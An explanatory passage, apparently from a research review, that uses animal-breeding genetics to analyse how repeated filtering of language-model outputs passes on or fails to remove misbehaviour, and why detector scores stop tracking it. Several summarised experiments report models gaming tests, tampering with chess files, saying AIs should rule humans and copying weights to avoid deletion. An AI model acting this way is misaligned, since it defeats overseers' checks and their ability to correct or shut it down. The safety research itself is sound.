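Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, come closest to measuring a heritability for misbehaviour in a language model. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting a direction from its activations while it ran. They trained a student only on the weakened teacher's answers to harmless prompts, then gave both models 100 harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers. Their ratio divides the student's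 increase in unsafe answers, measured against a control trained on the unweakened teacher's answers, by the teacher's increase.

| Strength of weakening | Qwen2.5: teacher | Qwen2.5: student | Ratio | Llama-2: teacher | Llama-2: student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
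| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The ratio has the form of a heritability, with whole models as the individuals. But the breeder's equation requires a constant ratio, and here the ratio grows with the size of the change. A Llama-2 teacher that gave unsafe answers to 45% of harmful requests had almost no effect on its student, while one at 94% had a large effect. A value measured under strong selection could therefore be badly wrong for a mild filter. The highest Llama-2 figure is less reliable than the others because 19% of that teacher's answers were garbled.

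#### When a trait passes on

Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student began as the same model. Vo and colleagues cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that if the two models share their starting weights, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that starting from the same weights helps a student model pick up its teacher's preference but isn't necessary. They gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparable control. Among Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. With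 different starting weights and a different order of training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so transfer does not require LoRA. How much the choice between LoRA and full training matters for large models remains unclear.

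The wording at the start of a conversation can determine whether the trait appears. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained under Qwen's standard opening instruction named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that instruction, but in 12.9% when the instruction was blank. Vo and colleagues found that owls disappeared from their tenth-generation students' answers under a blank instruction. The students' activations still leaned in the owl-loving teachers' direction on every prompt, so a developer who tested only the answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

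Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns an internal direction that reproduces the teacher's bias, because this helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Number frequencies alone can carry some of the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

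A model that inherits one trait can also pick up related ones, much as selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears in Belyaev's foxes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave each teacher model one of thirty favourite colours and found that students' preferences often shifted towards similar colours too. Sometimes a student's preference shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's.

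The model that generates the filtered data and the model trained on it normally share a starting point, since developers usually train a model on its own outputs or those of a closely related model. If they restart from an earlier version, the kept outputs could restore part of the tendency, even though the filter removed the outputs that showed it. This is an inference from experiments on preferences and refusals, none of which tested whether a tendency to cheat survives the removal of cheating outputs from a model's own data.

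The selecting model can also be a source of traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judging model with a favourite animal scored a student's lists of invented words or numbers, and the student picked up the preference through the scores. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that gives a model an instruction and keeps existing examples according to how well they agree with the instruction. The student acquires a bias from the selector rather than from whoever wrote the examples. A language model used as a misbehaviour detector might likewise select for some of its own habits along with honesty.

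### Honest answers written under a bad prompt

A 2025 experiment used something much closer to a misbehaviour filter. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. To produce the training data, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it hacked in 28% of its outputs. They sampled ten outputs per problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked the result by hand.

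They then trained the model on the same honest outputs in two ways. Ordinary filtered training, which kept the hack-encouraging instruction in the prompt, reduced hacking on new problems of the same kind. Hacking rose above its original rate when they removed the instruction before training. Since the training data contained no hacks, this second result fits the last row of the table above, where R and S have opposite signs.

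The most likely explanation is the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. The filter judged only the final solution, so it kept many outputs in which the model had thought about hacking and then solved the problem properly. Training on these outputs with the instruction removed taught the model to think this way without being told to.

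The instruction was an environmental influence, like a cow's pasture, but removing it before training made its effect heritable. The model learned to produce by default what it had previously produced only on request.

The effect depended on how often a model already hacked. Training on the same data without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates of hacking. If a model's reasoning already mentions hacking, the examples may add little bad reasoning and many good outcomes. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

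The cause is disputed. The researchers argue that the effect can't be purely subliminal, because data from GPT-4o-mini also affected other models. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so part of it may still be subliminal. One reader suggested that the filter favoured problems where hacking was unnatural, so that talk of passing the tests was the most hack-like behaviour left to reinforce. Several readers proposed training on the answers without the reasoning, which could separate some of these explanations, but the published results don't include that test.

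The dataset had only 146 examples, all from one kind of coding task, although the researchers also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version. A language model provided the labels, and the researchers found and removed by hand two or three hacks it had missed. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result shows that honest outcomes in the data don't guarantee a more honest model, but it is too narrow to show how often filtering backfires.

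It also raises the question of whether training only filters a model's existing behaviours or changes the computation that produces them. The answer affects how far any breeding analogy holds.

### Removing one trait and leaving its relatives

A filter can remove its target from the data and still leave a correlated trait behind. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues built a dataset of 1,073 short dialogues about harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each one, the user explains how they will grade the answer, and the assistant exploits the grading method instead of doing the task well. For example, if the user plans to count polite phrases, the assistant can fill a poor email with them. The researchers used a language model to remove any dialogue with harmful or dishonest content.

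After training on this data, GPT-4.1 unsurprisingly exploited new grading methods. It also tried to cheat in 94% of chess games by tampering with the game's files. On unrelated questions, it sometimes recommended harmful acts or said that AIs should rule humans, and in some tests it tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. The rate of harmful answers rose even though the filter had removed harmful advice from the training data.

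Training a model to game grading rules in harmless ways also made it give more harmful advice, which breeders would call a correlated response. The two behaviours look like different traits in the data, but they increased together as if they shared an inherited part. Training on the full variety of tasks produced this wider misbehaviour, but training on the coding dialogues alone did not. Heavily diluting the examples of gaming with ordinary dialogues did not prevent it.

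The misaligned answers were less frequent than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. The tasks were also simpler than those that models hack in practice, and the researchers trained the models on written examples, not by reinforcement learning. They deliberately filled the data with reward hacking, so the experiment does not estimate what remains after an ordinary filter. It does show that a screen for one kind of misbehaviour is a poor guide to the effect of another kind that passes it. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

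### What a heritability would mean for a model

Breeders call R ÷ S the realised heritability when they calculate it from the results of a selection experiment. To calculate it for misbehaviour in a language model, developers would have to measure R and S from true rates, not detector scores, and use the same mix of prompts for the old and new models. A ratio of 1 would mean that the new model misbehaves at the same rate as the filtered data, and a ratio of 0.16 would mean that about five sixths of the improvement seen in the filtered data is lost in training.

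The ratio would also need a control, because training on unfiltered outputs can change a model too. In Konig and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen2.5 control student gave unsafe answers to 6% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the ordinary teacher. A fair test of a filter would compare a model trained on the kept outputs with one trained on an equally large random sample of all the outputs. Measuring the result without relying on the same detector is a separate design problem.

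The ratio is noisy when misbehaviour is rare. At the weakest setting in the same experiment, the Qwen2.5 teacher's rate rose from 4% to 5%, and the student's rate was 7%, compared with 6% for the control. The resulting heritability of 1.00 is based on a difference of one answer in each pair of models, and Konig and colleagues treat it as unreliable.

No published study appears to have measured a realised heritability for misbehaviour in a language model under detector filtering. Yoon and colleagues calculated one for image detail, in a loop that discarded no images. Konig and colleagues reported ratios of 0.25 to 0.61 for misbehaviour, but they altered the teachers directly and selected nothing. The perfect-labels experiment did filter a model's outputs for honesty, but the response went in opposite directions depending on whether one instruction stayed in the prompt.

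That last result would not trouble a breeder much, because the heritability of growth in pines also differs between greenhouse and field. A developer could still use a measured ratio for the next round if the conditions stayed the same. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the developer would need a new measurement after changing the base model, the size of the LoRA add-on or the opening instruction.

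## What happens when the filter is applied again and again?

Strictly, the breeder's equation predicts the response to only one generation of selection. Hill (2010) explains in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* that selection changes how common each gene variant is, and therefore how much inherited variation remains. Breeders add up the responses of successive generations to get the cumulative response. If nothing else changed, ten generations would give ten times the response of one. With a misbehaviour filter, both the strength of selection and the variation it acts on can change from round to round.

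### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

In the running example, the filter drops the worst-scoring 10% of outputs, and the misbehaviour rate falls from 1% to 0.85%. The average detector score falls by 0.5 × 0.195, or about 0.1 standard deviations. If the developer keeps the same threshold, only 8.4% of the new outputs exceed it, so the second round selects less strongly than the first. The developer could instead keep dropping the worst 10% by lowering the threshold every round. The table shows results for both policies, assuming that the heritabilities, the genetic correlation and the spread of outputs stay constant.

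| Rounds completed | Fixed threshold: outputs flagged | Fixed threshold: misbehaviour rate | Fixed 10% share: misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 0.74% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.53% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.36% | 0.18% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.22% | 0.02% |

With a fixed threshold, the first ten rounds lower the misbehaviour rate by 0.64 percentage points, and the next ten lower it by only 0.14. Flagged outputs would fall just as fast if the genetic correlation were zero and misbehaviour stayed at 1%, so a fall in flagged outputs is poor evidence that misbehaviour is falling.

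Discarding a fixed share of the data each round maintains the selection pressure, but a growing proportion of the discarded data is good. After ten rounds, the threshold has dropped to a score that 38% of the original outputs exceeded. The filter still discards a tenth of the data, but fewer than one in fifty of the discarded outputs can be bad. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because selection can weaken the correlation between score and conduct.

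Selection also reduces variation. Dropping the worst-scoring tenth reduces the variance of the scores by 29%, because extreme scores contribute most to it. In animals, much of this loss is temporary. Full siblings receive different random halves of their parents' genes, and this shuffling accounts for half of the inherited variance in a randomly mating population. Hill notes that if very many genes each have a tiny effect, as is usually assumed, the variance within families falls only through inbreeding. The variance between families falls by an amount that depends on the strength and accuracy of selection. Geneticists call this reduction the Bulmer effect.

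Under the standard theory, selection as mild as in the running example would lower the inherited variance of an animal trait with a heritability of 0.5 by about 12% within a few generations. The response per generation would settle about 9% below its initial value.

In models, new prompts and random sampling take the place of this shuffling, but it isn't known how much of the resulting variation training can pass on.

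### Selection limits

A population that stops responding to selection has reached a selection limit. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers bred fruit flies for high or low resistance to alcohol. After 25 generations, the resistant lines withstood exposure for about 18 minutes on average and the sensitive lines for about 3. Ten more generations of selection produced almost no response.

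In the best-known long-term selection experiment, not every line has reached a limit. Breeders in Illinois began the experiment in 1896, selecting maize from a single population for high or low protein and for high or low oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations.

| Grain content | Starting population | High line | Low line |
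|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The low lines did stop responding to selection. According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, measurement limits ended progress towards low oil, and the plant's physiology ended progress towards low protein. Both lines still had inherited variation, and they responded quickly when the breeders reversed the direction of selection at generation 48.

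Filtering out misbehaviour resembles selecting maize for low oil, since the trait can't fall below zero and the instrument may stop detecting differences before the trait reaches zero. If nearly all outputs get the detector's lowest score, selection stops even if the model still tends to misbehave. The maize reversal also suggests that if later training happens to reward cheating, it could quickly undo many rounds of filtering, though nobody has tested this in filtered models.

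Chance losses of useful variants set another limit. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* puts the expected limit at about 2Ne generations, where Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by chance at the same rate. The Longshanks mice had 14–16 breeding pairs per generation and an Ne of 46, so their limit would be around 90 generations. After 17 generations, their legs were still getting longer at a steady rate. If anything like this rule holds for filtering, a developer who keeps thousands of outputs per round is unlikely to reach this limit.

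Similar mice selected for wheel running or nest building stopped responding to selection after 20–25 generations, possibly because some other form of selection opposed the breeders' choices. The same could happen in training, where a reward for passing tests can favour cheating while the filter selects against it. The two pressures might balance at a misbehaviour rate well above zero.

A population with no variation left may still move past its limit. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, once new mutations have supplied variation. Training can likewise produce behaviour that earlier models never showed, including new ways to misbehave.

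### Why rare, hidden tendencies persist

Breeders have particular trouble removing a recessive fault, which appears only in animals that inherit two copies of a faulty variant. Animals with one copy, called carriers, look normal but can pass the variant on.

Suppose the faulty variant makes up a share q of all copies of a gene, and that animals mate at random. A share q² of them have two faulty copies and show the fault, while a share 2q(1 − q) are carriers. The breeder identifies every affected animal and breeds from none of them. Among the rest, the variant's share is

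q′ = q(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q²) = q ÷ (1 + q)

Taking reciprocals gives 1/q′ = 1/q + 1. Each generation adds one to 1/q, so after t generations

1/q(t) − 1/q(0) = t

Halving the variant's frequency from 50% to 25% takes two generations, but halving it from 1% to 0.5% takes 100 (1/0.005 − 1/0.01 = 100). At a frequency of 1%, only one animal in 10,000 shows the fault, while about 198 are carriers that the breeder can't tell from the others. These carriers have 99% of the faulty copies.

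The number of visible cases can fall quickly at first. If 1% of animals show the fault, the variant has a frequency of 10%, and halving the share of affected animals takes about four generations. Reducing that share to one in 10,000 takes 90 generations.

A carrier would be a model output that shows no misbehaviour but still passes on a tendency to misbehave when a model trains on it. The honest solutions written after reasoning about how to pass the tests fit this description, since training on them without the original instruction increased hacking. So do the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls. Another candidate is ordinary work by a model that cheats only when a problem is very hard and the tests can be tampered with. If those two conditions rarely occur together in the filter's prompts, almost all of that model's outputs will look clean.

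The parallel is loose, so the figure of 100 generations is not a forecast for rounds of filtering. The 1/q formula depends on variants pairing at random, and outputs don't pair. All the outputs also come from the same weights, so they may not divide into carriers and non-carriers. Training on honest work could weaken a hidden tendency that the filter never detected, or leave it untouched.

The more general problem does apply to models. A filter can act only on what appears in the outputs, so the more rarely a tendency shows, the less directly the filter selects against it. Breeders can find carriers with a DNA test, or by mating a suspect animal to an affected one and checking the offspring. A developer's closest equivalent is to use prompts that bring out the hidden behaviour before filtering, such as very hard problems with a loophole left open.

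### A perfect learner

The breeder's calculation assumes that the outputs spread out again after each round. The opposite extreme is a perfect learner, which reproduces the filtered data exactly. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when such a learner trains repeatedly on selected samples of its own output.

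Their model of selection comes from image generators that offer several pictures for a user to choose from. The generator produces K candidates, each with a score r that reflects what users like. The user picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, and the next model trains only on the pictures that users picked. If p(x) is the probability that the current model produces output x, the next model produces it with probability

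p′(x) = p(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 other outputs from the same model. An output with an average chance of winning has an H of 1 and stays equally common. For a filter, H(x) is the chance that the filter keeps x, divided by the share of all outputs that it keeps.

Because high-scoring outputs gain probability at every step, the average of e^r rises. Ferbach and colleagues prove that it rises in each round by at least

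(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) ÷ e^(r*)

where r* is the highest score the original model can reach. As the outputs become more alike in score, the variance shrinks towards zero and so does the gain. If the original model gives some probability to the very highest score, the process ends with only its top-scoring outputs, in their original proportions to one another.

In the Price equation, the transmission term is zero for a perfect learner, so all change comes from selection. Selection sorts the original model's outputs but adds no new variation, so the response must eventually stop.

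The result depends heavily on whether the detector's misses are random each round or always of the same kind. If the detector catches 80% of bad outputs, wrongly flags 1% of good ones and makes its errors at random each round, a perfect learner that starts with a misbehaviour rate of 1% would reach 0.2% after one round, 0.04% after two and 0.008% after three. The threshold model with a heritability of 0.5 predicts that the rate would still be above 0.9% after three rounds. But if the 20% of bad outputs that the detector misses all belong to one kind of cheat, which it never catches, even a perfect learner would stay at about 0.2%, however many rounds the developer ran.

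Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and used a classifier's scores to choose 2,500 to keep. When the score was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes dominated within ten rounds. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of pictures became steadily more uneven, even though the score did not single out any class. Selecting on a detector score could similarly favour topics or styles that the detector scores as safe.

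*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves the same convergence when people's choices are noisy and vary from person to person. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change with the model, which alters where the process settles and adds the risk that the preferences drift.

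#### Thirty rounds of selecting for safety

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to repeated misbehaviour filtering. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 500 responses in each of 30 rounds. Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe, scored the responses. Those rated safer were more likely to be selected, and the model then trained on the selected ones.

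The model's safety score rose, but its responses became less helpful and more repetitive. When the researchers selected for safety alone or for helpfulness alone, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct ended at 0.47–0.49, compared with about 0.60 when they alternated between the two at random. The alternating version kept both scores competitive and predicted held-out text better.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, alternating between two scores leads to a stable mixture of outputs that score well on one or the other. A developer could therefore preserve some variety by selecting for usefulness as well as for a low detector score. The experiment can't show how far true misbehaviour fell, because the same classifier was used to select responses and to measure safety. The selection was also softer than a filter, since a response that scored badly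 could still be selected.

### The breeder's equation over six rounds

Yoon and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have applied the breeder's equation itself over several rounds of training. They worked with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and used a Fourier transform to measure a picture's fine detail as the energy in its high spatial frequencies.

A setting called the guidance scale stood in for selection. At a high scale, the pictures developed saturated colours and repetitive patterns over the six rounds. At a low scale, they blurred until they had no structure. An intermediate scale slowed both kinds of damage, though the best value differed between datasets.

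#### The theorem

The theorem describes a normally distributed trait when every round of selection removes one fixed share of individuals from the bottom of the distribution and a different fixed share from the top. Let c₁ be the selection intensity and c₂ the kept group's variance divided by the whole group's. Let VP be the total variance and VE the non-inherited part. The argument has three steps.

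- The mean changes by heritability times the selection differential, or h² × c₁ × √VP. This is the ordinary breeder's equation.
- The inherited variance in the next round equals the total variance of the kept group, c₂VP.
- Each round adds fresh non-inherited variance, so the new total is c₂VP + VE.

Because c₂ is less than 1, repeating the last step brings the total variance to VE ÷ (1 − c₂). The inherited share of that total, the heritability, is then c₂. Substituting both into the first step gives the long-run change in the mean per round:

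c₁c₂ ÷ √(1 − c₂) × √VE

So the mean moves by the same amount every round, without limit. New variation keeps arriving and becoming heritable here, whereas Ferbach and colleagues' perfect learner runs out of variation.

The second step differs from the standard rule. In animals, selected parents pass on only the inherited part of their differences, and the shuffling of genes adds variation within families. Yoon and colleagues' rule turns all the remaining variation into inherited variation, as if the effects of good pasture became genetic in the calves. Without selection, c₂ would be 1 and the total variance would grow by VE every round, whereas in a large, unselected animal population it stays constant.

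The rule has some merit when the learner is a model, because training can copy a feature of a picture regardless of what caused the feature. But it fits poorly with the first step, in which offspring inherit only a fraction of their parents' advantage.

The rule also changes how much a developer would expect to gain from discarding more data. Keeping only the top 5% has more than ten times the selection intensity of dropping the worst 10%, so with equal heritability the breeder's equation predicts a first-generation response more than ten times as large. In Yoon and colleagues' theorem, the long-run changes per round are nearly the same, at 0.31 times √VE for keeping the top 5% and 0.26 times √VE for dropping the worst 10%, because strong selection leaves so little variation to inherit.

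#### The fit to the pictures

The researchers took the starting mean (0.027) and inherited standard deviation (0.056) from the original pictures. They set the non-inherited standard deviation at 0.25, more than four times as large. They then chose selection shares to match each guidance scale: the top 5% for the high scale; about half the pictures, with a slight preference for detail, for the middle one; and the lower 30% for the low one. All three simulated curves follow the measured ones closely.

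A close fit is not a strong test of the variance rule, because the experiment had no filter and the researchers chose the shares separately for each curve. The published comparison of all three scales also uses only one of the four datasets, pictures of Pokémon. A better test would discard a known share of outputs, measure heritability in the first round, and predict the later rounds before running them.

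### Model collapse

The worsening pictures are an example of model collapse, in which models lose quality or variety as they train on the output of earlier models. Selection is one cause, and another is genetic drift, the random loss of variants when each generation is a limited sample of the one before. Drift can occur even without filtering.

Gilestro models a learner that copies the frequencies in its training sample exactly. Each round of n samples multiplies the expected diversity (the chance that two random outputs are of different kinds) by 1 − 1/n. With 8,850 samples per round, the number of outputs kept in the first filtering example, ten rounds would reduce diversity by only about 0.1%. Rare behaviour is much more easily lost. An output type with a frequency of one in 10,000 has about a 41% chance of being absent from a sample of that size, and an exact copier would then never produce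 it again.

A rare kind of cheating or a rare skill could disappear in this way. However, a misbehaviour that has vanished from the data may survive in the model, because real networks do not copy their training data exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, the networks that generated sequences still gave some probability to items missing from that data.

The usual protection against collapse is to keep older data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the theory that collapse follows when each round's outputs replace the previous training set, but not when they accumulate alongside the original data. Gilestro finds that the number of real samples added in each round matters, whatever their share of the total. Ten per round preserve about 95% of the original diversity. Protecting a skill that appears in one real example in 10,000 takes about 10,000 real examples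 every round, and the skill can still be lost by chance.

These results are about drift, but older data give weaker protection when something also pushes the outputs in one direction. Yoon and colleagues found severe damage even when they accumulated data from all earlier rounds. When they replaced 90% of the generated pictures with real ones, their measure of distance from the original pictures still doubled in six rounds. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mixing real pictures with selected ones kept the ten classes roughly balanced while the average score rose and then levelled off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a generator when an adversary had manipulated the selection.

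Older data can also bring back the misbehaviour. Suppose a tenth of each round's training data consists of unfiltered outputs from the original model, which misbehaved 1% of the time. With the detector that catches 80% of bad outputs at random, a perfect learner's misbehaviour rate would settle at about 0.12% instead of approaching zero, because the old outputs would reintroduce bad examples as fast as the filter removed them. Geneticists would call this immigration. A developer can avoid it by adding examples that people have checked for honesty instead, although checking 10,000 of them every round to protect one rare skill would be expensive.

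## Why does a detector score stop tracking misbehaviour?

The forecasts for repeated filtering kept the genetic correlation between score and conduct at 0.6 in every round, but breeders would not expect it to stay constant. Geneticists know of at least six ways a marker and a target trait can become less correlated, and most of them would weaken a detector even if the model never learned to hide anything. No study appears to have separated these causes in a language model, so their counterparts in training are inferred from genetics.

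### Range restriction

A detector's score may hardly predict which outputs are bad among those that passed the filter, even if the model has not changed. These outputs all have similar scores, so the remaining differences in their behaviour are mostly due to things the score never measured. Statisticians call this range restriction. A developer who labels a sample of these outputs and finds that the score predicts poorly therefore can't conclude from that alone that the model has learned to fool the detector.

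For normally distributed scores, filtering removes a share k of their variance:

k = i(i − t)

Here i is the selection intensity and t is the cut-off in standard deviations, counting cleaner scores as higher. If the filter keeps the best-scoring 10%, i is 1.755 and t is 1.28, so k is 0.83 and the kept scores have only 17% of the original variance. An observed correlation r between score and conduct becomes

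r(kept) = r × √(1 − k) ÷ √(1 − kr²)

A correlation of 0.6 therefore falls to 0.29 among the kept outputs.

The genetic correlation falls less. The filter sorts outputs by the whole score, and only part of the score is inherited, so the inherited variance of the score shrinks by h²k instead of k. This follows from the formulas for truncated selection in *Genotype-environment interaction on human cognitive function conditioned on the status of breastfeeding*. The target's inherited variance shrinks by r²h²k, where r is now the genetic correlation, which becomes

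r(kept) = r × √[(1 − h²k) ÷ (1 − r²h²k)]

The table applies both formulas to the filters from the running example, with a heritability of 0.5 for the score and both correlations starting at 0.6.

| Outputs dropped | Score variance removed (k) | Observed correlation among the kept | Genetic correlation among the kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-scoring 1% | 6% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Worst-scoring 10% | 29% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
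| Worst-scoring 50% | 64% | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| All but the best-scoring 10% | 83% | 0.29 | 0.50 |

In every row, a one-point difference in score still corresponds to the same difference in conduct, on average. A random sample labelled before filtering would still show a correlation of 0.6 between score and conduct. Developers who want to know whether a detector has got worse should therefore test it on unfiltered outputs.

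### The Bulmer effect

Some of the loss passes to the next generation. Misztal, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging issues in genomic selection*, give the simplest demonstration. Suppose two genes each have a useful variant, and each individual has one copy of each gene. A quarter of the population has both useful variants, a quarter has neither, and half has one or the other. Selection multiplies the first group by 1 + s and the second by 1 − s. With s = 0.4, the first group grows to 35% and the second shrinks to 15%, while the two mixed groups stay at 25% each. Linkage disequilibrium, which was zero, is now

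0.35 × 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.01

or −s²/16 in general. The minus sign means that the useful variants now occur together less often than chance would predict. An individual with one of them could become a parent without the other, so among the parents each variant tends to make up for the absence of the other. This negative association is what reduces the inherited variance in the Bulmer effect.

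An output can likewise get a clean score because the work is honest or because the wording is bland. Even if honesty and bland wording are unrelated at first, they become negatively associated among the outputs that pass. A model trained on those outputs might learn the association. In animals, the reshuffling of genes halves this kind of association in each generation if the genes are on different chromosomes. If breeders kept the best-scoring 10%, the genetic correlation would be 0.50 among the parents but about 0.56 among their offspring. No known process in training undoes the association in this way.

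Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, worked out where this process settles when breeders select on a prediction from DNA markers. Each generation starts with half of the previous generation's reduced variance in predictions, plus a fresh half from reshuffling. The variance settles at 1 ÷ (1 + k) of its original value, and an initial accuracy r settles at

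r(settled) = √(r² ÷ [1 + k(1 − r²)])

If breeders select the top 5%, k is 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.80 falls to 0.70. The markers initially capture 64% of the inherited variance and miss 36%. Selection shrinks the captured part to 34% of the original inherited variance but leaves the missed 36% unchanged, so the missed part makes up a larger share of what remains.

Accuracy falls less when selection is noisier. Van Grevenhof and colleagues compared selection on markers with selection on the measured trait, both starting with an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy fell to 0.39 with markers, but only to 0.47 with direct selection. Laboratories read markers almost without error, so selection acts on the same part of the variance in every generation. Measurements of the trait are imprecise, but they reflect all of the inherited variance. A detector that gives an output the same score every time is more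 like the markers.

For a detector with a perfectly heritable score and an initial accuracy of 0.6, the formula gives a settled accuracy of 0.55 if the filter drops the worst 10% each round, and 0.48 if it keeps only the best 10%. Since k can't exceed 1, this detector's accuracy can't fall below 0.47 however severe the filter is. If the correlation on unfiltered outputs falls well below 0.47, something other than the Bulmer effect is probably responsible.

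The effect is also modest in at least one real population. Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020) report in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield* that it reduced the genetic variance in a breed of dairy sheep by about 10%.

Developers who combine several scores into one number can create the same negative association between the components, because a very helpful output can pass with a mediocre safety score, and vice versa. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* compared selecting plants on a combined index with setting a separate threshold for each trait. After a few cycles, the correlation between the traits was less favourable under the index than under separate thresholds, but the overall gains were equivalent.

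### Recombination

A breeder's marker is often only a neighbour of the gene that matters. If M is a version of the marker and A is the useful variant of the gene, their linkage disequilibrium is the share of chromosomes with both, minus the share expected by chance:

D = p(MA) − p(M) × p(A)

When an animal produces eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, which can separate M from A. This is recombination. If it separates them with probability c, random mating shrinks D by the factor 1 − c in each generation, so after t generations

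D(t) = D(0) × (1 − c)^t

c is 0.5 for a marker on a different chromosome from the gene, and might be 0.01 for a marker close to the gene. The table gives the share of chromosomes with M that also have A, assuming that M and A each have a frequency of 50% and always occur together at the start.

| Generations | c = 0.5 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 52% | 97.5% |
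| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 80% |

If a marker and a gene recombine 50% of the time, inheriting the marker doesn't predict inheriting the gene. This distant marker loses half of its association with the gene in one generation, while the close one takes 69 generations. Abasht, Sandford and colleagues (2009) found that associations between nearby markers in commercial laying hens remained high after one generation (*Extent and consistency of linkage disequilibrium and identification of DNA markers*).

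Some markers are linked to a gene variant only within families, so one version of a marker may accompany the useful variant in one family and the harmful variant in another. Breeders must work out the pairing again for each family in every generation. According to *Genetics and genomics of disease resistance in salmonid species*, breeders selecting for disease resistance in salmon and trout would have to expose every family to the disease each time. A detector may have a similar limitation if it relies on phrases that accompany cheating in one line of models but not in another.

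Models have no chromosomes, so c has no direct equivalent. The closest counterpart is any training that changes how an output looks without changing what it does. For example, a detector might rely on code comments that mention a test, and training for shorter answers might remove the comments but leave the cheating. Such an association need not fade steadily. It could survive many rounds and then disappear when the developer changes the training recipe.

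Recombination gradually makes a marker less predictive whether or not anyone selects on it, but selection speeds up the decline. *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (Jannink, 2010) cites a simulation in which predictions lost accuracy much more quickly when breeders selected on them than when the animals mated at random.

### Fixation

A marker is fixed when every individual has the same version of it, so breeders can no longer use it to tell which individuals are better. In a randomly mating population, the variance of a marker with frequency p is proportional to 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when p reaches 1. Because breeders select on the marker directly, it can become fixed while the gene it was meant to track still varies.

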